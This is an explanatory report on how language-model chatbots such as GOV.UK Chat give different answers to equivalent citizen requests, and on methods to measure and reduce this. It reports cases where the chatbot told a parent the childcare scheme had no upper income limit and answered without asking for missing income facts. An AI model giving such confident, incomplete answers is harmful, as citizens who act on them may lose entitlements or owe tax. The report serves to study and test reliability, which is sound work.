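# Inconsistent language model answers to equivalent citizen requests: measuring them, reducing them and judging them against the law

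## Why one question can get different answers

Public bodies now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer citizens' questions, summarise what citizens write and help decide their cases. These models do not reliably give the same answer to the same question. Two people in the same circumstances can be told different things about what the rules allow them, and usually neither can find out.

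Two British parents who use Tax-Free Childcare, a scheme that helps working parents with childcare costs, could ask GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot, the same question and get different answers. Each earns £99,000, expects a £1,000 pay rise and asks whether it will affect their eligibility. Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates, put this question to the chatbot around its launch in May 2026. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, the chatbot replied that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit". The second parent, who is hypothetical, gets the answer that the official guidance supports. Under the rules on GOV.UK's *Tax-Free Childcare* page, nobody can claim if they or their partner expect an adjusted net income (roughly, taxable income minus certain reliefs) of over £100,000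 for the tax year. A parent at exactly £100,000 still qualifies, but would lose eligibility with one pound more.

So both parents hear "yes", but only one of them learns that a small bonus could be expensive.

The two parents sent equivalent requests. Requests are equivalent when they share every material fact, and they should then get the same substantive answer, whatever their wording and whoever sends them. A material fact is one that the governing rule makes relevant to the answer, here the parent's income. The substantive answer is the part of the output that affects the citizen (the decision, amount, deadline or next step), not its phrasing. The parents' answers differ in substance because they give one parent a reason to watch a threshold and the other a reason to ignore it.

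### How a language model writes an answer

A language model calculates, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next in a text. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for", where the model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

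Sampling means making each pick at random according to those probabilities. Out of a hundred runs, about 44 would continue with "all" and about eight with "that". Each pick is added to the text the model uses to calculate the next one, so an early difference tends to spread. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of opening its reply to a parent with "Yes" and a 10% chance of opening with "That depends". After "Yes", it will mostly give reasons for a yes. One parent in ten will get a different kind of answer because of that first random pick.

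Temperature is the setting that makes sampling more or less random. If p(w) is the original probability of a piece w, the probability at temperature T is

P(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over every piece v in the vocabulary. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5, "all" in the textbook example rises from 44% to 58% and "that" falls from 8% to 2%. At 2 the four options move closer together, to 35% for "all" and 15% for "that". At zero the software always takes the most probable piece. Developers can also discard the improbable pieces before the draw. A lecture from the University of Washington, *Large Language Models*, illustrates the alternative with a sentence that sampling from the full vocabulary might produce: "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel."

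Setting the temperature to zero only partly fixes inconsistency, because the way servers carry out the arithmetic can still change the result. The setting is also not always available. GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's models, and Real Python, a programming site, notes that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

The citizen's question is only part of the text that the model works from. The public body adds its own instructions, usually in a system prompt, which the University of Virginia defines as a hidden prompt that sets the model's behaviour for the whole conversation. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built GOV.UK Chat, explains in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that the chatbot's instructions tell the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, adds in its transparency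 record of October 2025 that the service asks the model to ignore what it learned in training. Such an instruction makes some continuations much less likely but does not rule them out.

The public body also supplies documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of approved texts and gives the model the best matches along with the question. At the time of DSIT's record, GOV.UK Chat had about 100,000 pages, split by heading into roughly 700,000 sections. A separate model had turned each section into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The service converts each question in the same way and finds the sections whose numbers are closest to the question's. It then re-ranks them to favour current and relevant guidance, and Claude writes the answer from the top-ranked sections. A language model also sorts incoming questions (greeting, request for advice, answerable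 question), and another check can block a finished answer.

Answers can begin to differ at any of these steps. On the Tax-Free Childcare page, the £100,000 limit appears in a list near the top, while the section headed "Your income" gives only the minimum a parent must earn. If the search returned the income section without the list, the text given to the model would include no upper limit. This is a guess at what went wrong for Neidle, but it shows how an answer can stay close to official guidance and still be false.

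The checks can vary too. A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. At first it replied that it could not give advice or could not answer. On her third attempt she got a message that the response had not met the service's content guidelines. Only the phrasing changed between attempts, since none of the replies gave her any information.

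### Four sources of difference

Answers can differ by chance alone, even when there is no difference between the citizens. If someone sends exactly the same input again, the model may sample different words and produce a different output. This is called run-to-run variation. A citizen who asks only once will never notice it.

People also put the same case in different words. One parent writes "I'm on £99,000 and getting £1,000 more, is that over the childcare limit?" and another writes "My pay is going from £99,000 to £100,000, does that change my childcare money?" The material facts are the same, but only the first parent mentions a limit, which may affect both the search and the answer. Phrasing sensitivity is a difference in the substantive answer caused by rewording alone.

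Messages can contain demographic cues, which are anything that signals a person's group, such as a name, dialect, occupation or stated identity. GOV.UK Chat rejects questions that contain phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers, which software can recognise by their pattern, but a dialect has no such pattern. Removing every personal characteristic would also be wrong, because some are material facts. For example, Tax-Free Childcare normally ends in the September after a child turns 11, but for a disabled child it runs until the September after they turn 16.

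A chatbot's prompt can include earlier conversation, which can change the answer. A parent who has just been asking about redundancy may get a different reply about childcare from one who asks about childcare first. Some services also keep a record between visits. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* says that the service groups each user's interactions into a history so that they can continue over several sessions. Personalisation goes further by adapting answers to what a service has stored or inferred about a user, which helps when the stored facts are material and correct.

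When two real citizens compare their answers, all four may be at work at once, and the comparison alone will not separate them.

### Information, summaries and decisions

How much a difference matters depends on what the public body does with the output. Giving information carries the least legal weight. DSIT records that GOV.UK Chat neither makes decisions nor assists them, and the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) describes a tool that "does not attempt to provide advice". Neidle complained that it gives the impression of doing so, and in practice information and advice are hard to separate. A parent who is wrongly told that they do not qualify may never apply, which leaves them no decision to appeal against. Citizens bear most of the risk. Which? points out that a taxpayer who acts on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may also face a penalty.

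Summarising matters more, because an official reads the model's shortened version of a citizen's letter, claim or objection. Government Transformation's *AI-powered GOV.UK Chat to streamline access to public services* mentions UK systems for analysing responses to public consultations, which are a fairly mild case because no single person's entitlement depends on them. But if two parents send equivalent letters and one summary drops the sentence about a child's disability, the official unknowingly decides the two cases on different facts, and the affected parent may never see the summary.

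The most consequential use is deciding a case or recommending a decision, such as refusing a benefit or proposing an amount. If equivalent requests then get different answers, the state is treating two people differently, and the duties of equality and administrative law apply directly. This use includes recommendations that an official has to sign, particularly if the official nearly always signs them.

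The best-known government chatbots of 2026 give information. The United States launched America.gov in September, which draws on more than 29,000 official sources and cannot yet file applications, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). Singapore was testing a chatbot for official information in August, as CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reported. The US Office of Personnel Management, which opened a chatbot for federal workforce statistics in October, warns users that "results may vary even when similar questions are asked", as quoted in MeriTalk's *OPM Launches AI Chatbot for Federal Workforce Data* (2026).

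### GOV.UK Chat and its 90%

GOV.UK Chat began as a prototype in July 2023 and went through two public pilots. GDS released it without publicity to GOV.UK app users on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that month, so the potential audience is much larger. The chatbot answers from about 80,000 pages of guidance. These do not include the more detailed manuals of HMRC, the tax authority, according to ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026). In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the tool as experimental.

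Most coverage repeats the 90% accuracy figure from the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), up from 76% in the earliest benchmark. Subject experts and automated tools counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. This is a fairly strict test, and many of the answers that failed it addressed only part of the question.

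Neidle's answer would fail it on any reading. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, a consultancy's commentary, gives a softer version of the reply, which said that no upper limit affected the person "at that level". In that version, the "yes" was correct for a parent with an adjusted net income of £100,000, but the reply still left out the threshold.

GDS also reports that the chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only questions that got an answer, and both figures apply to the same mix of questions, about 79% of in-scope questions get a fully accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90), and the rest get a flawed answer or none.

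### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is an average over many answers, so very different services can have the same accuracy. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, defines consistency as giving materially the same answer to the same question over time and when people ask it in different ways. The natural measure of inconsistency is the disagreement rate, the probability that two equivalent requests get different substantive answers.

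Three services can each be right 90% of the time but fail in different ways. The first is always wrong about one type of case, which makes up a tenth of its requests. The second is always wrong for the tenth of citizens who share some demographic cue, though their cases are the same as everyone else's. The third is wrong at random one time in ten for everybody. If each request has one right answer and one wrong one, the chance that two of the third service's answers to the same request differ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

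| How the service fails | Same citizen asks twice: chance of different answers | Two random citizens with the same case: chance of different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on a rare type of case | 0% | 0% |
| Always wrong for one group | 0% | 18% |
| Wrong one time in ten for everyone | 18% | 18% |

An ordinary accuracy test, which asks each question once and counts the right answers, gives all three services the same score. Asking each question twice exposes the random service, but the service that fails a whole group still passes. Comparing the answers given to citizens with the same case exposes both of these services but doesn't show which is which. The service that is always wrong about the rare case passes every consistency test, so its error can be found only by checking its answers against the rule.

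Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make a similar point about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. They argue that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They propose running each task several times and scoring its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. They measure sensitivity to rewording separately, which is sensible because a service can give the same answer every time it receives a message and still respond to the wrong features of that message.

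Real services probably mix all three patterns, but the evidence so far suggests that errors cluster. In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group reports that it tested GOV.UK Chat on a small sample of tax questions and found accuracy below 90%. One answer said that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax, but such a gift generally counts as a disposal at market value and can be taxable. The Open Data Institute sent more than 22,000 prompts about public services to general-purpose models and found that quality varied most on specialised or less common queries, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. One model gave wrong conditions for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. These models were tested without GOV.UK Chat's search and checks,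 so their error rates do not apply to it, but the pattern may well apply. If so, people with unusual circumstances may keep getting wrong answers when they ask again.

GDS lists reliability, defined as "consistent performance and answers", among its six criteria for judging the chatbot. Its account of the pilots gives figures for accuracy, answer rate and speed, but not for how often the same question gets the same answer.

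## Deciding which requests must get the same answer

To measure how often a chatbot treats equivalent requests differently, a public body first needs a set of requests that it knows are equivalent. GDS's testing software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, already takes a list of user inputs with expected outputs, collects GOV.UK Chat's actual outputs and compares the two. GDS could use it to test consistency by adding a column that records which inputs describe the same case.

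Filling in that column is partly legal work, because it depends on the rule whether two cases are the same.

### From the rule to a list of facts

Test writers should start from real questions where they can, since these include complications they might not think to invent. In *Calculating adjusted net income for tax free childcare/15 free hours*, a thread on HMRC's community forum, a parent posting as harrietking23 listed a £100,000 salary, employer health insurance worth £812.76 a year and pension payments of £146.76 a month. The salary and insurance together exceed the Tax-Free Childcare limit. But pension contributions lower adjusted net income, as AJ Bell's *Beat the £100,000 tax trap* explains, and these bring it down to about £99,050 even before any tax relief.

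The £100,000 limit comes from regulation 15 of *The Childcare Payments (Eligibility) Regulations 2015* and applies to the adjusted net income that a parent expects for the tax year. So a salary alone does not show whether a parent is within the limit, and neither does a pay rise without a start date. Suppose a parent on £99,000, with no other income or reliefs, gets a rise of £1,500 a year halfway through the tax year. They expect £99,750 for that year and remain eligible, but they lose eligibility the next year, when they expect £100,500.

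The *Tax-Free Childcare* page lists the other material facts, including the partner's income, the child's age, whether both parents work, their immigration status and whether they claim Universal Credit. The test writer should specify all of these and keep them the same in every request. Otherwise the model may fill a gap differently each time, and nobody will know why the answers differ.

A suitable base case is a parent who works full time and has a working partner on £40,000 and a four-year-old who lives with them. The parent expects an adjusted net income of £99,000 this tax year and asks whether a pay rise that adds £900 before the year ends will affect their Tax-Free Childcare. The family meets every other condition for the scheme.

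### Writing the versions

Each version should change one thing about the base case.

| Version | Expected adjusted net income | Right decision | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | £99,900 | Keeps the scheme | Starting point |
| Same message again | £99,900 | Keeps the scheme | Run-to-run variation |
| Same facts, new wording | £99,900 | Keeps the scheme | Phrasing sensitivity |
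| Same message, different name | £99,900 | Keeps the scheme | Response to a demographic cue |
| Rise of £1,000 | £100,000 | Keeps the scheme | Exact limit |
| Rise of £1,001 | £100,001 | Loses the scheme | Positive control |

The first four rows are equivalent requests, but the last two differ from them in a material fact. The limit applies to each partner separately, so a couple who earn £100,000 each can qualify, but a couple who earn £30,000 and £100,001 cannot (MoneySavingExpert).

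A positive control is a test case in which a material fact changes, to check that the model's answer changes when it should. Without one, a chatbot that told every parent they were still eligible would look perfectly consistent.

Tax software developers have used a similar method for years, because the correct tax for an invented person is hard to work out. A tester can instead compare two taxpayers who differ only in that one is blind, and check that the software gives the blind taxpayer a lower tax burden. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) describes this example of metamorphic testing, which checks the relation between two outputs rather than each output alone. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024) connects the idea to legal precedent, under which similar cases must get similar rulings.

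The method also works for a series of cases in which a tester raises the parent's income in small steps. The decision should change exactly once, between £100,000 and £100,001. A control far above the limit, say £110,000, helps explain a failure at £100,001. A model that gets the control right has trouble with the boundary, while one that fails the control too may be ignoring income altogether.

The controls should cover more than income. For example, a 12-year-old is too old for the scheme unless disabled, so deleting the sentence about the child's disability from a request should change the answer.

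### Checking that the facts survived

A rewrite can change the case without anyone noticing. "About £99,000" is vaguer than "£99,000", which matters this close to a limit. "I take home £99,000" refers to income after tax, so it implies a much higher salary. Changing "Will I lose my childcare money?" to "Will I keep it?" changes the right answer from no to yes even though the decision is the same, so the test should record the decision rather than the word.

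Researchers make this last mistake too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report that they withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, a benchmark for models that grade other models' answers, partly because one of their rewritten instructions reversed the question. This error made every grader look less stable than it was. Their software now checks that both wordings allow the same answers and that neither reverses the other, but they acknowledge that such checks cannot establish that two wordings require the same judgement.

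People have to read the rewrites to check that they state the same facts as the original. A reader who has not seen the original can fill in a form for each version, with a line for every material fact and the option "not stated". If the forms differ, the rewrite needs repair. This check should be finished before anyone sees the chatbot's answers, because an embarrassing answer makes it tempting to find fault with the rewrite.

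### Missing facts, implied facts and tone

Neidle's question to GOV.UK Chat gave an income of £99,000 but did not say whether this was adjusted net income, and the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory points out in *The model is not the service* that the chatbot did not ask. His question is therefore not equivalent to the base case, where the right reply is simply that the parent keeps the scheme. The right reply to Neidle is either that he keeps it as long as his adjusted net income does not go over £100,000, or a question asking for that figure. Two requests that leave out the same fact are still equivalent to each other, so a chatbot that asks one parent for the figure and guesses it for another has treated them differently, even if it guesses correctly.

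This kind of gap is common. LITRG told GOV.UK Chat about a pension of £33,000 and asked whether the winter fuel payment had to be repaid. The chatbot said no, although the charge depends on whether total income exceeds £35,000. In tests by the Open Data Institute, a model gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment deadline without asking for its legal form, which determines which return it must file and when.

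GOV.UK Chat can ask clarifying questions, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. A tester should therefore prepare a second message that supplies the missing fact, use it with every version of the request, and score both the first reply and the final answer.

When it is unclear whether a fact about a citizen is needed, an expert can try answering the request without it. If the answer is the same, the fact was not material in that case. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of check in *Beyond Case Law*, where they wrote questions about Korean fire-safety law that should be answerable only with two linked legal documents. They removed 1,076 questions that could be answered from the first document alone and 58 that could not be answered even with both.

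Other facts are implied. A parent who writes "my wife's at home with the baby" may mean that she is on maternity leave, which normally counts as work under the scheme, or that she has no job, which usually rules the family out. If all the readers enter the same value on their forms, the tester can count the fact as stated. Otherwise, the message belongs with the incomplete requests.

Tone and length are harder to judge, because two answers can contain the same facts and still leave readers with different ideas of what to do. LITRG's winter fuel answer went on to suggest checking the income threshold, but LITRG worried that people would stop at the confident first line. A difference in the next step, such as "apply now" against "you may not need to apply", should count as a difference in substance. For other differences in tone and length, it seems best to record how long each answer is and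 how early the decision and the limit appear, and to report these separately. LITRG did not measure what readers did, so there is little basis for treating every late caveat as a different answer.

### Three ways to score sameness

Suppose the chatbot's first answer to the base case is "You keep it. You lose it only if your adjusted net income goes over £100,000." The required facts are the amount of the limit and the kind of income it applies to. Three scoring rules treat other answers as follows.

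| Second answer | Exact match | Same decision | Same required facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You'll still qualify, as £99,900 is under the £100,000 limit on adjusted net income." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "You'll still qualify. The scheme has no upper income limit." | No | Yes | No |
| "It depends. The limit is £100,000 of adjusted net income." | No | No | Yes |
| "You'll lose it, because you earn over £99,000." | No | No | No |

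Only the first of these matches in substance. Exact match rejects it anyway, comparing only the decisions accepts Neidle's error, and checking only the list of facts accepts an answer that never reaches a decision. The sensible rule for advice is to include the decision in the list of required facts. Exact match is still useful where the output is a code, a date or an amount, provided that software first converts "£1,000" and "1000 pounds" to the same form.

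Rigid matching of answers can make models look much more sensitive to wording than they are. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions under 12 wordings of the instructions. With conventional automatic scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model graded the answers for meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

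They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. That is right about average accuracy, but in their own human check only 73% of the questions got the same mark under all 12 wordings. The average can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and a citizen gets only one of those answers. Marking each answer right or wrong also misses cases where two answers are wrong in different ways, so a consistency test should compare what the answers tell the citizen.

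### When a model does the grading

People can grade a few hundred answers, but larger tests usually need a model as grader, and its mistakes distort the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out a standard correction for reported accuracy, which also works for disagreement. Let d be the true disagreement rate, s the share of real disagreements that the grader catches and c the share of real agreements that it recognises. The grader will report a rate of

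r = d × s + (1 − d) × (1 − c)

and solving for d gives

d = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

If 5% of pairs really disagree, and the grader catches 90% of disagreements and recognises 95% of agreements, it will flag 9.25% of pairs as disagreeing, and just over half of those will be false alarms. The formula recovers the true 5% only if the tester knows s and c, which requires people to label a sample of agreeing and disagreeing pairs. Lee and colleagues give an example with a weaker grader in which about 200 labelled answers narrow the confidence interval to 10 percentage points. That is too wide for a rate of 5%, so people should also read the flagged pairs.

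The correction fails if the grader is better at judging one version than the other. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a real 2-point improvement is measured as a 0.25-point decline, because the grader is 3 points less likely to recognise good answers from the new version. In a paired test, the same error could create or hide a group gap, so the human-labelled sample should include answers to both versions.

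A stronger grader gives fewer inconsistent verdicts but does not eliminate them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the weakest of eight graders changed its verdict in 32% of cases when two answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the strongest family. Majority votes added little when the graders tended to make the same mistakes. In *JudgeSense*, rewording the grading instruction made 25 graders less consistent on all four tasks, especially when they had to give a rating from 1 to 5. Asking a grader whether an answer gives the limit as £100,000 is therefore better than asking how similar two answers are.

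### CitizenQuery-UK

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes CitizenQuery-UK, the largest public test of this kind for British services, built at the Open Data Institute with partners including NASA. The researchers collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a model write questions and expected answers from them, in the style of real posts on forums such as Reddit. Each question has an invented sender with an age, education, income and region. The full set has 22,066 question-and-answer pairs. For the published results, they ran seven models on 7,355 pairs and four ChatGPT models on samples of 500.

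A grader, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the expected answer. Precision is the share of claims that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, capped at 1. The factuality score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For instance, if an answer makes ten claims, five of them supported, and the expected answer contains six facts, the answer has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.83 and a score of 0.63. The researchers also measured how often models abstained (gave no real answer) and how many more claims they made than the expected answer contained.

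Without example answers in the prompt, mean scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi-K2 to 0.87 for Claude-4.5-Haiku. Models abstained on at most 1.4% of questions and made 5 to 17 claims too many. When the researchers added three example answers, six models wrote less, and five of them also scored lower.

The factuality scores may be too high. Claude's median of 0.92 is possible only if at least 86% of an answer's claims were supported, yet its answers made on average about 17 more claims than there were expected facts. The grader probably matched several claims to the same fact or accepted some that had no real support. Claude was also the grader, and it gave its own answers a higher mean score than those of ChatGPT 5.2.

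The finding most relevant to consistency is the wide spread of scores, with standard deviations from 0.18 to 0.36. This spread is between different questions, because each model answered each question only once, at a temperature of zero. The Open Data Institute takes it as a sign that models are "inconsistent and hard to rely upon", but a model that always gave the same good answer about passports and the same bad one about Guardian's Allowance would also have a wide spread of scores, with a disagreement rate of zero.

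The invented senders don't help either, because each has their own question and expected answer, so a difference between the answers two senders receive may only reflect a difference between their cases. The abstention measure also has no category for asking the citizen for a missing fact, which is sometimes the best reply. The dataset could still save a tester much of the work. They could take one question, check its expected answer against the current rule, and write new versions of the question that keep every material fact.

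## Measuring differences between identical requests

The simplest consistency test is to send a service the same message several times and compare the substantive answers. The facts, wording and sender stay the same, so any difference is run-to-run variation. Testers need to measure this variation first, because differently worded messages can also get different answers by chance.

### How a score becomes a word

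A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any number, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(i) is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then

P(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary.

Suppose an answer about Tax-Free Childcare has got as far as "You will", and the only plausible next tokens are "keep" and "lose". Only the difference between their scores then matters. If "keep" leads by m, the formula becomes

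P(keep) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

With a lead of 2.2, "keep" has a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1, 99% at 0.5 and 75% at 2.

The software then uses a random number to pick the token. These numbers come from a formula with a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same series. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a fixed seed can reproduce a run exactly if the model, its input and the arithmetic also stay the same. Customers of a hosted model usually cannot control the arithmetic, so neither a fixed seed nor a temperature of zero removes all the variation.

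### Why answers change at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example that keeps only three digits, so 1,230 plus 23.4 makes 1,250. This rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, so adding another 4 still gives 1,230. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. A model's scores come from a vast number of additions, which keep more digits but can also give different results in a different order.

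The order in which the software adds numbers changes because servers process requests from several users together, in a batch, to save time. The size of the batch affects how the software splits up long sums. A citizen's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that a graphics chip gets exactly the same result every time it repeats the same multiplication. It therefore rejects many engineers' earlier explanation that answers differ because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by the developers of another program for running models, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the differences.

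Processing requests together may not be the only cause of these differences. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found that on one type of chip the output varied even when the server processed a request alone, until they switched off one software component. In one answer, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which reversed the order of two competing tokens and changed the rest of the text.

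Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. This method, called deterministic serving, made the model slower.

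The 80 texts may not all differ in substance. All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and both are true. An exact-match test would count this as a disagreement, although neither answer would disadvantage a citizen.

Batch effects can change what a system does. Qi and colleagues report a test with 188 requests that required the model to write an instruction for another program. For two of them, about 1%, the instruction changed when the other requests in the batch changed. Many users expect no variation at the setting used in the test.

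### Near-ties

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much these rounding effects change token probabilities. They ran exam questions 50 times, varying the other requests processed alongside them, on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and four types of chip. The large changes were in probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by 5 points or more.

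The softmax formula explains the pattern. Rounding changes the scores by similar amounts everywhere, but the same change in score changes the probabilities more when two options have close scores. If "keep" and "lose" have equal scores, an extra 0.1 for "keep" raises its probability from 50% to 52.5%. If "keep" already has a probability of 99%, the same 0.1 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

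Larger batches increased the variation, while model size made little difference in a separate comparison of four models from one family. One of the four main models was a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its probabilities varied about as much as the others'. But longer texts have more places where a near-tie can occur. If one token in a thousand flipped, about 10% of 100-token answers and 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain a flip. Many of these flips would only change the phrasing, and different reasoning can still lead to the same decision, so a tester should compare the final answers.

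Fu and colleagues suggest that one run may be enough to estimate how sensitive an answer is, if the tester can see the token probabilities. Finding cases worth repeating would then take little compute. The method probably works best when a single token determines the decision, and less well for a reasoning model, where the decision may be determined hundreds of tokens earlier.

### The disagreement rate

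For a yes-or-no decision, let p be the share of runs that say "eligible". Two identical applicants get different decisions if the first hears "eligible" and the second does not, which has a probability of p(1 − p), or the other way round, which has the same probability. The disagreement rate is therefore

D = 2p(1 − p)

When p is 90%, this gives a rate of 18%, the same as for the service that is wrong one time in ten. The rate is still 2% when p is 99%, and it is highest, at 50%, when p is 50%.

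A chatbot often has more than two possible outcomes, because it can also ask for a missing fact or give no answer. The rate at which two identical requests get different outcomes is then 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the outcomes. If 85% of runs say that the parent keeps the scheme, 10% say that it depends and 5% end in an error message, two parents get different outcomes 26.5% of the time. Leaving out the error messages would make the service look more consistent than it is.

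To estimate the rate from a test, the tester compares every run with every other and calculates the share of pairs that differ. If 18 of 20 runs agree and the other two give the opposite answer, 36 of the 190 pairs differ, or 19%. The 190 pairs come from 20 runs, so a confidence interval that treats them as 190 independent observations would be far too narrow. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) avoids this by leaving out or resampling whole runs when calculating its intervals.

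The tester should calculate the disagreement rate for each case first and then average across cases. Suppose half the cases always get "eligible" and the other half always get "not eligible". Pooling all the runs gives p = 50% and an apparent rate of 50%, although the real rate is zero.

Even an accurate average can hide how much consistency varies between cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two models that compare other models' answers, using a temperature of 1, and found that about 14% of verdicts would change on a second run. The verdict never changed on many of the 29 questions, but it was close to random on a few. A public body should therefore publish its worst cases along with the average, because the average doesn't show which cases get inconsistent answers.

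### How many runs are enough

If the less common answer has probability q, the chance that it never appears in n runs is (1 − q)^n. When q is 14% and n is 20, this is about 5%. So 20 identical answers do not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that about one citizen in seven would get a different answer.

| Runs, all with the same answer | The other answer may still have a probability of up to | The disagreement rate may still be up to |
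|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 38% |
| 20 | 14% | 24% |
| 60 | 5% | 9% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

Researchers often repeat each question only ten times. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of ten answers are the same. This standard is fairly lenient, since a question on which the model gives its usual answer only 90% of the time would pass about 74% of such ten-run tests.

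Testers rarely need to run every case 300 times, which would be expensive. They can instead send 300 different cases twice each. If no pair differs, the average disagreement rate for cases of that kind is probably below 1%. This is weak evidence about any single case. If a case gets a minority answer 10% of the time, two runs have only an 18% chance of showing a difference, compared with 65% for ten runs and 88% for 20. It makes sense to send every case a few times, then do more runs of those whose answers changed and those close to a legal limit, such as the parent who expects £99,900.

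Hydari and Iqbal point out that retrieved documents, memory and live data can change between runs, so the tester also has to check that the requests were identical. It helps to do the test twice, first through the whole service and then by sending one saved input straight to the model. If the answers vary only in the first test, the search or another step around the model is the likely cause.

Some services store an answer and return it when the same text arrives again, which makes the model look perfectly stable. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) therefore bypassed this storage when sending requests twice. A citizen who changes a single word might not get the stored answer.

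Runs should also cover several days and both busy and quiet hours. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a case that got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs at a temperature of zero on one day. Six days later, all three runs gave the opposite answer. A tester who had stopped after the first day would have reported a stable service. A change to the model or its servers could explain the reversal.

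### The homelessness-services study

The most worrying result for public bodies comes from *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models could decide which homeless households should get help first. Communities in the United States usually score each household using a questionnaire about matters such as health, income and where they sleep. The researchers had these questionnaires for 1,584 households in St. Louis. Because the data was confidential, they used two small models from 2024 that could run on their own computers, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B.

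Researchers showed a model two households at a time and asked which should get transitional housing, a scarce and more intensive form of support than an emergency shelter. An algorithm then combined the choices into a full ranking, moving households up when they won comparisons. The researchers ran the whole procedure twice with each model and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders.

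| Group | Households | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
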